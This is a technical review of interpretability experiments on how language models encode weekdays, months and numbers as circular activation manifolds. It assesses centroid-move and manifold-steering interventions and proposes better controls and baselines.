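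Clustering algorithms need a baseline, since an algorithm set to find two clusters will always return two. Splitting a single bell-shaped cluster down the middle already makes the variance around the two new means 64% lower than around the old one. Small groups are even harder to judge, because a flat boundary can separate seven hidden states with thousands of entries however one divides them. The safest approach is to find the dividing direction with half of the questions and check whether the other half forms two humps along that direction.

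If the researcher already suspects a second variable, such as the step or the wording, regrouping by that variable is more informative than a blind search. The share of an answer group's scatter that the variable explains is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g \lVert c_{a,g} - c_a \rVert^2}{\sum_{q \in Q_a} \lVert h_q - c_a \rVert^2}$$

where $g$ runs over the subgroups, $n_g$ is the number of questions in a subgroup and $c_{a,g}$ is its mean hidden state. An irrelevant variable also explains something by chance. With $n$ questions in $G$ subgroups, the expected share is $(G-1)/(n-1)$, or 16% for 20 questions in four subgroups.

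### Regrouping the weekday sums

Grouping weekday questions by step size as well as answer reveals separate circles in Llama 3.1 70B. With seven starting days and steps from 1 to 20, there are 140 questions, 20 for each answer. Averaging by answer alone gives seven centroids, which can form only one ring. Wurgaft and colleagues also split the steps into four blocks of five, which gives 28 centroids. At layer 70, these formed a stack of rings arranged like a curved cylinder, and the model's outputs were more uncertain on the rings for larger steps.

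The single ring would have hidden the second dimension completely. If the four rings lay at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, the pooled centroids would lie at 1.5, between the second and third rings. Each centroid would average hidden states from easy and hard sums, and a spline through the centroids would also run between those rings.

Four blocks are too few to show whether the height changes gradually with the step. The stack could consist of 20 thin layers, or of a few clusters that don't line up with the blocks. Treating each step separately wouldn't clearly distinguish these possibilities, because each answer would have only one question and one starting day. A ring of answers could then equally be a ring of starting days. Blocks of seven steps (1 to 7, 8 to 14 and 15 to 21) would be better than blocks of five, because every answer would occur once with each starting day in each block.

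### Sensitivity around the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues test the space between the weekday centroids. They start from earlier findings that small changes have little effect on later layers within the regions of hidden states a model normally produces, but that the effect grows quickly at the borders between these regions. If the seven days are separate states, the model should be least sensitive to small changes near each day and most sensitive between days.

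They averaged hidden states at the weekday token after layer 2, using their 20 sentence templates, and fitted a periodic spline $s(u)$ through the seven centroids. They then moved the hidden state of a sentence about, say, Monday around this ring:

$$x = h + s(u) - c_{\text{Mon}}$$

Here $h$ is the sentence's original hidden state and $x$ is the state that replaces it. Because the formula adds a difference, each sentence keeps its own deviation from the centroid. They measured the effect at the full stop that ends the sentence.

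Equal steps around the ring barely changed the output near each day but changed it sharply between days. The hidden states in later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast grew with each layer. The unevenness therefore develops inside the network, before the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities.

To measure sensitivity at a single point, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each entry $y_i$ of the layer-28 hidden state changes with each entry $x_j$ of the layer-2 one. The Frobenius norm summarises the table in one number:

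$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} \right)^2}$$

They computed it at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. On the ring, the norm had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

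| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Most of the effect is in movement along the ring. The norm in the last row combines every direction in the hidden state, so a strong effect in one direction hardly changes it. The other directions show the same pattern weakly in Llama and Mistral and not at all in GPT-2 XL, so GPT-2 XL's spokes depend entirely on movement along the ring.

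### Clock time

If the points between Monday and Tuesday have a meaning, the time of day is an obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues checked the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported for phrases such as "very late on Monday" by using prompts with explicit times, of the form "It was 7pm on Monday."

They found that 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring of days. The first principal component varied with the hour, while the second and third contained the ring.

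Within the plane, early times were still shifted slightly but systematically towards the previous day, and late times towards the next. For clock times the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time evenly, each hour would span about 2.1°, and the hours of one day would extend roughly 25° either side of the day's centroid. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

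Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the shift. They gave it 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the hidden state at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On an evenly spaced clock, moving it halfway would correspond to 12 hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

This null result could also occur if the model didn't use the weekday token to predict the hour. A test with a second direction ruled this out. The direction was the average difference between hidden states for late and early times, with its component along the ring removed. Moving the hidden state the same distance in this direction made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later, and moving it the opposite way made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier. Information about the time is therefore available at the weekday token, but the model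 doesn't use the position around the ring to get it.

### Uncertainty between two days

The points between days might instead represent uncertainty. When a model is uncertain whether the answer is Monday or Tuesday, its hidden state could lie between the two centroids. This would fit what Wurgaft and colleagues found when they moved along the ring, where the output probabilities changed gradually.

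Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts with five levels of confidence, from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. Combining these levels with all 21 pairs of days, both orders and 32 endings gave 6,720 prompts. They recorded the hidden state's angle around the ring and its distance from the centre, at the final full stop after layer 28.

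As the prompt became less certain, the hidden states moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. At the even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt specified one day. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the hidden states lay along that day's spoke. Five other sets of phrasings, including some that stated odds or percentages, gave the same pattern.

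Their angles also stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, whether or not the prompt was certain. If that distance is to the nearer of the two named days, it supports the spoke pattern, because random angles would average about one day away when the named days are two apart. If it is to the nearest of all seven spokes, it is weak evidence, because random angles would average 0.25 days away.

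The researchers separated the two clusters before averaging, because a single average over both could be misleading. Suppose the even split between Monday and Wednesday puts half of the hidden states on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at 0.43 of the radius. On a regular ring, their average lies on Tuesday's spoke at 0.27 of the radius. Someone who plotted only the averages would conclude that the model represents this split as a weak Tuesday, although no prompt mentioned Tuesday and no hidden state lay near it.

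The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close for the clusters to separate cleanly, but those are the days the spline interpolates between. The prompts also describe uncertainty in someone's schedule, which may differ from the model's uncertainty about an answer. For example, a model can assign high probability to the statement that a flight "usually" leaves on Monday, even though the day of the flight varies.

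Still, uncertainty seems to vary gradually in these prompts, along a direction that the fitted curve leaves out. The stack of rings in Llama 3.1 70B is similar, since the more uncertain outputs came from different rings rather than different positions on the same ring.

### Natural text and shifts caused by context

The space between centroids could also represent something other than time or uncertainty, and the web excerpts of Gupta and colleagues can be used to look for other meanings. In these excerpts, hidden states for the same day scatter past the midpoint between neighbouring days, so in a plot of the raw hidden states the model would appear to fill the space between days.

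But most of this scatter was a shift common to all seven days. Subtracting that shift, without rotating the points, was enough to produce seven clusters, so the context had mostly moved the whole ring without turning it.

Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23. Subtracting an average of seven always removes some scatter, but if the versions had varied independently, it would have fallen only to 0.60. Allowing for this, the common shift accounts for about 85% of the squared scatter.

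This result is reassuring for weekdays, but the names of the seven days are unusually similar words. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied about 1,000 varied words in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* and concluded that context moves each concept differently. They put every word into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that drew attention to, for example, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of these five prompts minus that in the neutral one.

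The displacements depended partly on the kind of word. More concrete words moved in directions closer to the average (concreteness correlated with deviation from the average direction at −0.21 to −0.41). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). These correlations are modest, but the word-specific part of the displacements is more than noise, because Hu and colleagues could use the similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict the displacements of held-out words in three other models. Their predictions were clearly better than those made from shuffled similarities.

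They also report that the first principal component explains only 7% to 15% of the variation among displacements, and infer that no single direction dominates. That inference seems too strong, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, which removes any shift common to all words. Their measure of spread implies that a typical displacement pointed 38° to 50° away from the average direction, while unrelated displacements would be about 90° away. At those angles, a displacement's component along the average direction is 65% to 79% of its total length. Both papers therefore find a large common shift, and each of the varied words also has a sizeable shift of its own.

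Only the individual part of the shift is a problem for the averaging method, because a common shift cancels in a balanced set. If a question about films moves "Argentina" and "Japan" in different directions, the distance between their centroids depends on how many of the questions concern films, even when both groups contain the same number of them. One can check this by comparing distances computed separately for each relation or wording. In Rana's test across relations, the nearest centroid usually stays the same when the relation changes, but the distances could still change considerably.

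### How far the weekday results reach

Most of the evidence for separate states comes from centroids that group prompts by the day they mention, not by the day that answers a question. This probably makes separate states more likely, because the hidden state at a weekday token begins as the vector for that word, and there is no word halfway between "Monday" and "Tuesday". We should therefore expect seven clusters at this position after only two layers, whatever the model does with the days later.

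At the answer slot, the model has to compute the day, so its hidden states need not form seven clusters. Gupta and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test on the weekday sums of Wurgaft and colleagues. At the weekday token, they again found seven minima in sensitivity, and the model was 3.56 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as at the days themselves. At the answer slot in late layers, the response was smooth and the sensitivity much more even. They point out that the close match between the two manifolds was measured at the answer slot in layer 28, where equal steps have the most equal effects.

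They explain the smoothness by the short distance to the output, and a simple calculation supports them. If $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation and $w$ denotes the unembedding vectors, then

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{Wed}}}{p_{\text{Thu}}} = (w_{\text{Wed}} - w_{\text{Thu}}) \cdot h$$

The final hidden state is at 3.8 along this direction when the model gives Wednesday a probability of 0.90 and Thursday 0.02, and at 0.1 when the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45. Whenever the model splits its probability between two days, its final hidden state must lie between the usual positions for those days, at least along this direction. The space between centroids is therefore not empty at the end of the network. But this follows from how the model produces probabilities, so it is little evidence of whether earlier layers represent anything between Wednesday and Thursday.

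A useful next test would plot the individual answer-slot hidden states, layer by layer, for questions on which the model is uncertain. If the states already lay between two centroids soon after the model computed the answer, that would be evidence for a continuous representation. If they first clustered around a single day's centroid and spread out only near the output, that would favour separate states.

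Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion similarly, claiming only that the regions between weekdays have no meaningful intermediate values, not that the circular arrangement is spurious. They note that weekdays are discrete and may be especially likely to form separate states. They are also unsure how reliably low sensitivity identifies the hidden states that a model naturally produces, because nobody yet knows what causes the regions of low sensitivity. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the spline, since a different curve would pass through different points. The experiments on time and uncertainty are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how sensitivity is interpreted.

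### A concept with values in between

A continuous concept allows a more direct test, because the researcher can produce the intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its mean and standard deviation can take any value, so 350 is clearly a meaningful value between 300 and 400.

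They recorded hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. In one set of lists, the mean ranged from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. In another, the mean was 500 and the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200. In each case, the hidden states formed a smooth, curved band. Differences between individual lists help to fill such a band. The average of 100 numbers drawn with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 varies by about 10 from list to list, so even a group labelled "500" contains a range of values.

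Sarfati and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each of the nine means to identify the mean from a hidden state. The probes were 87% to 99% accurate on new data, depending on the layer. Probes for similar means had similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for neighbouring means, without training it. They would not expect this for categories such as cats, dogs and horses, which have no natural values in between. However, this result is about the probe directions, which need not have the same geometry as the hidden states.

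Even here, the hidden states don't always follow the curve from one value to another. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the average of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but the predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The hidden states made a corresponding detour off the curve. A curve through the centroids for means of 300, 350, 400 and so on, all with a standard deviation of 100, therefore describes where the hidden states settle for each mean, but not the path they take when the mean changes abruptly.

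Curves also proved unreliable away from the values used to fit them. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline through the centroids for different means and another through those for different standard deviations. They then tried to predict the centroid for a new combination by adding the two changes, for example moving the mean from 500 to 600 and the standard deviation from 100 to 50. The predicted centroids did not match the real ones, perhaps because the effects of the mean and the standard deviation interact. Two accurate curves were therefore not enough to reconstruct the surface between them, even though the concept was continuous in both directions.

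## Moving hidden states between centroids to test whether the model uses them

The evidence so far mostly describes where hidden states lie. To test whether the model uses their position, researchers have to change a hidden state while the model runs. The simplest change is a centroid move, which adds the difference between two activation centroids to the hidden state. A successful move shows that the model uses the hidden state's position, but not that it uses how the centroids are arranged relative to each other.

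### Moving wrong answers to the right centroid

Rana took test questions that a model had answered wrongly and changed the hidden state at the answer slot to

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

If the model outputs "Chile" for a citizen of Argentina, $c_{\text{given}}$ is Chile's centroid and $c_{\text{right}}$ is Argentina's. The original state is Chile's centroid plus a deviation specific to the question, and the move replaces Chile's centroid with Argentina's while keeping that deviation.

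He made the move in one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt, then let it generate its reply as usual. He tried seven depths between 20% and 90% of the network, with 121 to 233 wrong answers per model. As a control, he moved the same hidden states equally far in a random direction. He also moved them towards the centroid of a third answer of the same kind, and moved the hidden states of 200 correctly answered questions per model towards another answer's centroid.

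| Move at 90% of depth | How often the model then gives the target answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the right answer's centroid | 83% to 97% |
| Wrong answer in a random direction (target: the right answer) | 2% to 4% |
| Wrong answer to a third answer's centroid | 82% to 95% |
| Right answer to another answer's centroid | 68% to 89% |

Random moves changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases, but rarely to the right answer. In the third-answer control, moves towards an arbitrary third answer produced that answer almost as often as moves towards the right answer produced the right one. So near misses can't explain the result, even though many of the wrong answers were close to the right one and might have needed only a small push.

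### Why early moves fail

Before the onset layer, where the answer becomes readable, the same moves corrected only 0% to 1% of wrong answers, possibly because the moves were small. The centroids lie closer together in early layers, so a move is only 3% to 5% of the hidden state's length at 20% of the model's depth, compared with 42% to 49% at 90%.

Rana checked this in two ways, first by comparing moves of similar size on either side of the onset. At the last depth he tested before the onset, a full move was 5% to 8% of the state's length and corrected 0% to 1% of wrong answers. At the first depth he tested at or after the onset, half a move was 6% to 8% of the state's length and corrected 4% to 16% of wrong answers.

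He then enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B, whose onset layer is 10. At layers 3, 6 and 8, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected at most 2% of wrong answers, while a move of that size at layer 10 corrected 36%. Even a move of 44% corrected at most 4% at those earlier layers, the same as a random move of that size. These large early moves changed up to 28% of replies, but almost never to the right answer.

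The size of the early moves therefore doesn't explain why they fail. If the answer arrives at the answer slot only at the onset, as he suspects, it may override anything added there earlier. Or the early moves may point in the wrong direction for later layers, since he computes the centroids separately at each layer. One could test this by adding the difference between the onset layer's centroids at an earlier layer and checking whether the move then works, which would show that the direction was the problem.

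The moves also locate the change less precisely than readability does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest tested layers on either side of the onset are 11 and 16, so the moves could have started to work anywhere between them.

### When a late move writes the answer

The highest success rates come from late moves, which are also the hardest to interpret. Rana acknowledges that a large move close to the output could write the answer into the hidden state. At the end of the network, the log-odds between two single-token answers depend linearly on the normalised hidden state, so the log-odds at a centroid are the average log-odds of its group. Suppose the log-odds of Argentina against Chile average +6 for questions that the model answers with "Argentina" and −6 for those it answers with "Chile". Moving from the Chile centroid to the Argentina centroid then adds 12 to the log-odds of every question,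 so a question at −3, which favours Chile, ends at +9, which favours Argentina. The move has to work because we built the centroids from states that produce those words.

A random move is bound to fail for a similar reason. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. If the centroid move has a cosine of 0.3 with the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, a random move of the same length would change the log-odds by only about 0.6.

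He considers the onset and the failure of random moves the stronger evidence that the model uses the centroids. But at the end of the network, random moves would fail even if the later layers did nothing. His moves soon after the onset are more informative, because in Llama-3.1-8B half of the network still has to process the changed state.

A better late control would remove the part of the move along the unembedding vectors of the answer names. He did this to the hidden states when he measured readability, and it would work for the moves too. If the shortened moves still succeeded, later layers would have to be converting the rest of the centroid difference into the answer.

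### The same move at two positions

Gupta and colleagues made centroid moves on the weekday sums at the weekday token and the answer slot of Llama-3.1-8B. At the weekday token, a move should change the starting day and so the result of the sum. About 70% of these moves produced the correct new answer up to layer 14, but none did by layer 22. At the answer slot, none worked until layer 18, and 83% worked by layer 31. A move that has no effect leaves the original answer in place, so it scores 0% rather than the one in seven expected from guessing.

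The two curves fit the order in which the model computes the answer. The starting day reaches the answer slot in the middle layers, and the model adds the step there in layer 18. After that, changing the starting day at its own token no longer changes the model's output, but changing the answer at the answer slot begins to.

In later layers, the same researchers could still identify the day perfectly from the hidden state at the weekday token, but moving that state no longer changed the answer. Being able to read the day from a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the state affects the answer. Someone who tested only the answer slot at layer 10 might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model doesn't use the weekday circle, even though moving the hidden state three tokens earlier would have changed the answer.

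The factual questions might behave the same way. Before the onset, the useful information may still be at the subject's name, so a natural next test would be to move the hidden state at that position.

### Steering along the curve or along a straight line

A centroid move goes directly from one answer to another. Wurgaft and colleagues study what happens on the way. They replace the hidden state at the answer slot after layer 28 with 50 successive points between two centroids $c_a$ and $c_b$, and record the output distribution at each point. Straight-line steering uses the points

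$$h(t) = (1-t)\,c_a + t\,c_b$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Manifold steering follows the fitted spline $s$ instead:

$$h(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\big)$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the positions of the two centroids along the curve. They use 16 prompts, chosen at random whatever their correct answers, and up to 50 pairs of values per concept. For weekdays, that covers all 42 ordered pairs.

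Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday makes Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer along the way. Steering along a straight line makes the probability jump directly from Monday to Thursday, an effect called "teleportation". Near the middle of a straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes receive more probability than any single value of the concept.

To measure how natural the outputs are, they take the Bhattacharyya distance from each output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, which is the curve through the model's average unsteered outputs. They add up the 50 distances, and a lower total means more natural outputs.

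| Concept | Manifold steering | Straight-line steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Manifold steering does better by a similar factor each time, but both methods have high totals for ages. With manifold steering, the average output for ages is 0.10 from the behaviour manifold, which would be a Hellinger distance of about 0.31 if all 50 points were equally far away.

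They find the same contrast on the 5 × 5 grid of words that the model learns from its prompt. Steering along the fitted surface can change the column while keeping the row the same, whereas straight-line steering jumps. In the small video model, they steer a car from one position to another. The predicted frames show it moving smoothly up the hill when they steer along the curve, but blurring and then jumping to its destination when they steer along the straight line. These frames are better evidence than the position probabilities used elsewhere in that experiment, because the model's own decoder draws them. The car also has real positions between its start and its destination, whereas there is nothing obvious between Monday and Tuesday.

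### Why the straight line jumps

The jump follows almost directly from how a model computes probabilities. If the final hidden state moves along a straight line between two centroids, the score of each token changes at a constant rate. At the midpoint, each token's probability is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends.

For example, give each day's output the probabilities used earlier, with 0.90 on the correct day, 0.04 on each neighbour, 0.008 two days away and 0.002 three days away. Scale them down by 5% to leave 0.05 for other tokens, and suppose that those tokens have the same probabilities at both ends. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the output is then

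| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | The other three days | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Tuesday and Wednesday never become the most likely day, and the other tokens together overtake both Monday and Thursday. Monday and Thursday each have a high probability at one end and a very low probability at the other, which makes their geometric means small. The other tokens have the same modest probability at both ends, so their share grows.

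The example therefore reproduces both oddities that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, using only the final conversion of scores into probabilities. In their experiment the altered hidden state passes through four more layers, so the match is only approximate. Still, an unnatural output halfway along a straight line is not by itself evidence that the model calculates with the curve.

### A matched baseline

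According to an appendix to the paper, straight-line steering replaces the whole hidden state, while manifold steering changes only its first 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's state. A difference between their results could therefore come from the shape of the path or from how much of the state each method replaces.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For weekdays and letters, the 64 components contain everything that distinguishes the prompts, so manifold steering replaces all of it. If the 16 steered prompts come from the same sets, the two methods insert the same vector at each centroid, and the difference in results for weekdays and letters must come from the path. For months and ages, the 64 components can miss some of the variation, so the two methods aren't matched there. The ratios for months and ages are close to those for weekdays and letters,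 which suggests that the mismatch has little effect, but the effects could also cancel.

A matched baseline would change the same components along both paths. Let $V$ contain the 64 directions as columns, and let $m$ be the average hidden state. For both methods, the new state is

$$h'(t) = h + V\big(z(t) - V^{T}(h - m)\big)$$

where $z(t)$ is a point on either the spline or the straight line, given in the 64 coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues already use this straight line as a comparison in the reverse test below, so they would only need to run the model on it. Replacing the whole hidden state along both paths would be another fair comparison. Doing both would show how much each of the two differences contributes.

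Even with matched components, the way the score is defined favours manifold steering. The manifold path from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the activation centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line misses both. If the model names those days at those points, its outputs pass close to the corresponding behaviour centroids, which lie on the behaviour manifold by construction.

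A better comparison would be a path of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday, which visits the same centroids without curving between them. In the worked example, leaving out the other tokens, the point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday gives each of those days a probability of about 0.45, so this path would also produce an orderly sequence. If it scored as well as the spline, the spline's advantage would come from visiting the centroids in order rather than from the curvature between them.

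One can also look separately at the 14 of the 42 ordered pairs that are neighbouring days. Neither path between neighbouring days passes through another centroid, so any remaining difference must come from the bend between the two days.

To test the role of the calendar, a researcher could draw the curve through the days in a scrambled order, such as Monday to Friday to Tuesday. The model would probably name the days in that order as the hidden state moved along the curve, so the orderly sequence of answers depends on the order that the researcher or the fitting method gave the curve.

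### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also run the test in reverse. They choose a path along the behaviour manifold and search for hidden states that make the model produce the outputs along that path. If the hidden states they find lie near the activation manifold, that is stronger evidence of a link, because the search doesn't use the manifold's location.

They proceed as follows.

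1. They take 20 target distributions along the behaviour manifold between two values, for example from Thursday to Sunday.

2. They describe a path among the hidden states by ten adjustable points joined by a smooth curve. They start with the points on the straight line between the two activation centroids.

3. They adjust the points to make the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets as small as possible. They average this over 16 prompts whose correct answer is the starting value.

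4. They measure how closely the resulting path follows the activation manifold.

The search can change only the first 32 principal components. Even so, many different hidden states could produce nearly the same output, because a weekday output has only seven independent probabilities.

The measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - n_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

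where $x_t$ is a point on the path found by the search, $n_t$ is the nearest point on the manifold path, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the points $x_t$. A path that lies entirely on the manifold path scores 1.

| Concept | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search started on a straight line and, for all four concepts, moved away from it towards the manifold. An incomplete search would therefore have understated the effect.

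The values are weaker evidence about the paths' shape. Evenly spaced points on the straight line joining the ends of a quarter circle would score 0.74 against the arc, although the same comparison for a half circle would give 0. A path can therefore score near 0.77 and still miss much of the curvature. The measure also uses only the directions that account for 99% of the manifold path's variation, so a large detour in another direction would not lower the score. Because it uses the nearest point, it also doesn't measure whether both paths progress at the same rate.

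For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on hidden states whose length fell outside the range between the two centroids' lengths. According to the paper, this discourages a shortcut through hidden states of very large length, which would produce similar outputs while lying far from the manifold. The outputs alone therefore don't always lead back to the manifold. The weekday result is cleaner because that search had no penalty.

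Some agreement is again likely so close to the output, because hidden states that produce similar probabilities must have similar positions along the directions that determine the scores. Repeating the search just after the onset layer would be more informative, because with many layers between the hidden state and the output, a return to the activation manifold would be harder to attribute to the final readout.

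### Replacing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues had earlier tested whether the circle alone is enough for a model to identify the starting day. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and changed the hidden state at the token "Monday".

They first took the five principal components with the most variation and fitted a linear map from them to a circle, on which day $d$ has the position

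$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

They then placed the hidden state at the position of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that only the two circle coordinates still identified a day. Without the averaging, the model might also have stored the day elsewhere in the hidden state, and that copy could have cancelled or imitated the effect of the circle.

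In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire hidden state with the one from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, which left the rest of the original state in place. The result was clearest for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model had copied the starting day to the last position.

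The test also worked with a circle that was not fitted to the weekday labels. For Mistral, they repeated it with the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8. On average, the score of the new answer then exceeded that of the old one by 2.01, which made the new answer about 7 times as likely. With the fitted circle, the difference was 2.58, or about 13 times as likely. At layer 6, the fitted circle from layer 8 no longer worked at all, while the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32. This makes it less likely that the effect came from a fit that suited only one layer.

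In a further test, they moved the hidden state across the whole disc, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the model determines the starting day from the state's direction from the centre.

These experiments show that two numbers are enough to set the day the model starts from, but they don't show how it then adds two days. Replacing Monday with Tuesday would change the answer from Wednesday to Thursday whether later layers rotated the state around the circle by two sevenths of a turn or looked up a number for the starting day and did ordinary addition.

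### Ordinary addition behind the months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* distinguishes between these two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model calculated on a circle of twelve months, the sums 2 and 14 would have the same position, because both lead to February. If it used ordinary addition, they would be different numbers until a later step converted them into months.

The researchers looked for the small part of a hidden state that carries a particular quantity. They trained a matrix $R$ with a few perpendicular columns of length one, eight for weekdays and months, and used it to transfer that part from one prompt to another:

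$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the hidden state of the prompt they changed and $h_c$ is the hidden state of the prompt they copied from. For example, they could transfer the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April". If the chosen part encodes the starting month, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October.

They then transferred the result of a sum between different kinds of question. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, such transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for weekdays, months and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers unaltered questions correctly.

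In the other direction, the model gave the sum from a month question as a number in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that month questions never require the model to represent the hundreds digit, so the transferred part does not determine that digit. The transfer never made the model answer with a month.

When the model named the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the transferred sum was still correct (here, 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases the hidden state at layer 18 contained the right sum, so the model must have made its mistake later, when it converted the sum into a month.

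The addition does use circles, but they belong to numbers. For a sum $n$, the model represents its position on several circles,

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T)\big), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100$$

The circle with $T = 2$ separates even from odd numbers, and the one with $T = 10$ identifies the last digit. The numbers 2 and 14 are 72° apart on the $T = 10$ circle, but they would coincide on a calendar circle with $T = 12$.

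To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers located them with probes trained only on plain addition, then used the circles to change the sums in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". The method worked for all the tasks, but only with positions ten times as far from the centre as normal. The researchers suggest that the circles may not fully control what later layers do. Such large changes may also have unintended effects.

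They found more direct evidence in individual neurons. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward block, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that block reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for weekdays and months are among these 28, so the model seems to reuse one addition mechanism for all of these tasks.

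Two of the neurons track whether the sum is even or odd. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. An imprecise sum could therefore produce the leftover probability on neighbouring answers that creates the ring of behaviour centroids. The ring would then reflect closeness between numbers, and the model could produce it without using a calendar circle.

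### Using a position without using the arrangement

Successfully moving hidden states between centroids, or along a curve through them, doesn't show that the distances between the centroids matter. A model could keep the seven days at seven random points and learn separately what to do at each one, so moving the hidden state to another day's centroid would work. Moving it along a curve through the points would produce the days in whatever order the curve visited them.

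To show that a model uses the arrangement of the days, an experiment has to distinguish this from merely recognising each day's position separately. One way is to test hidden states between the days. If the model added two days by rotating the weekday circle, a starting state halfway between Monday and Tuesday would give a result halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, and the output would change gradually with the starting position. Gupta and colleagues found step-like responses at the weekday token, which are consistent with a model that first maps the state to one starting day.

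Another way is to compare calculations that lead to the same answer, and the evidence from these comparisons favours ordinary addition. But it comes from one model and from questions that require counting forwards. *Arithmetic in the Wild* didn't test questions that require counting backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?", or questions about the time between two months.

It also leaves open how the model converts a sum such as 14 into February. The circle of answers appears at the answer slot during this stage, a few layers after the addition, so it could still play a part in the conversion or in choosing the word. Applying the intervention by Engels and colleagues at the answer slot after layer 25 could help answer this. The experiment would keep only the two coordinates of the answer circle, set everything else to its average, and check whether the model still gave the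 right month. If it did, the circle would be enough for the remaining layers to identify the answer. Testing whether the circle's calendar order also mattered would require a comparison with another plane in which the twelve months were just as easy to tell apart but in a different order.
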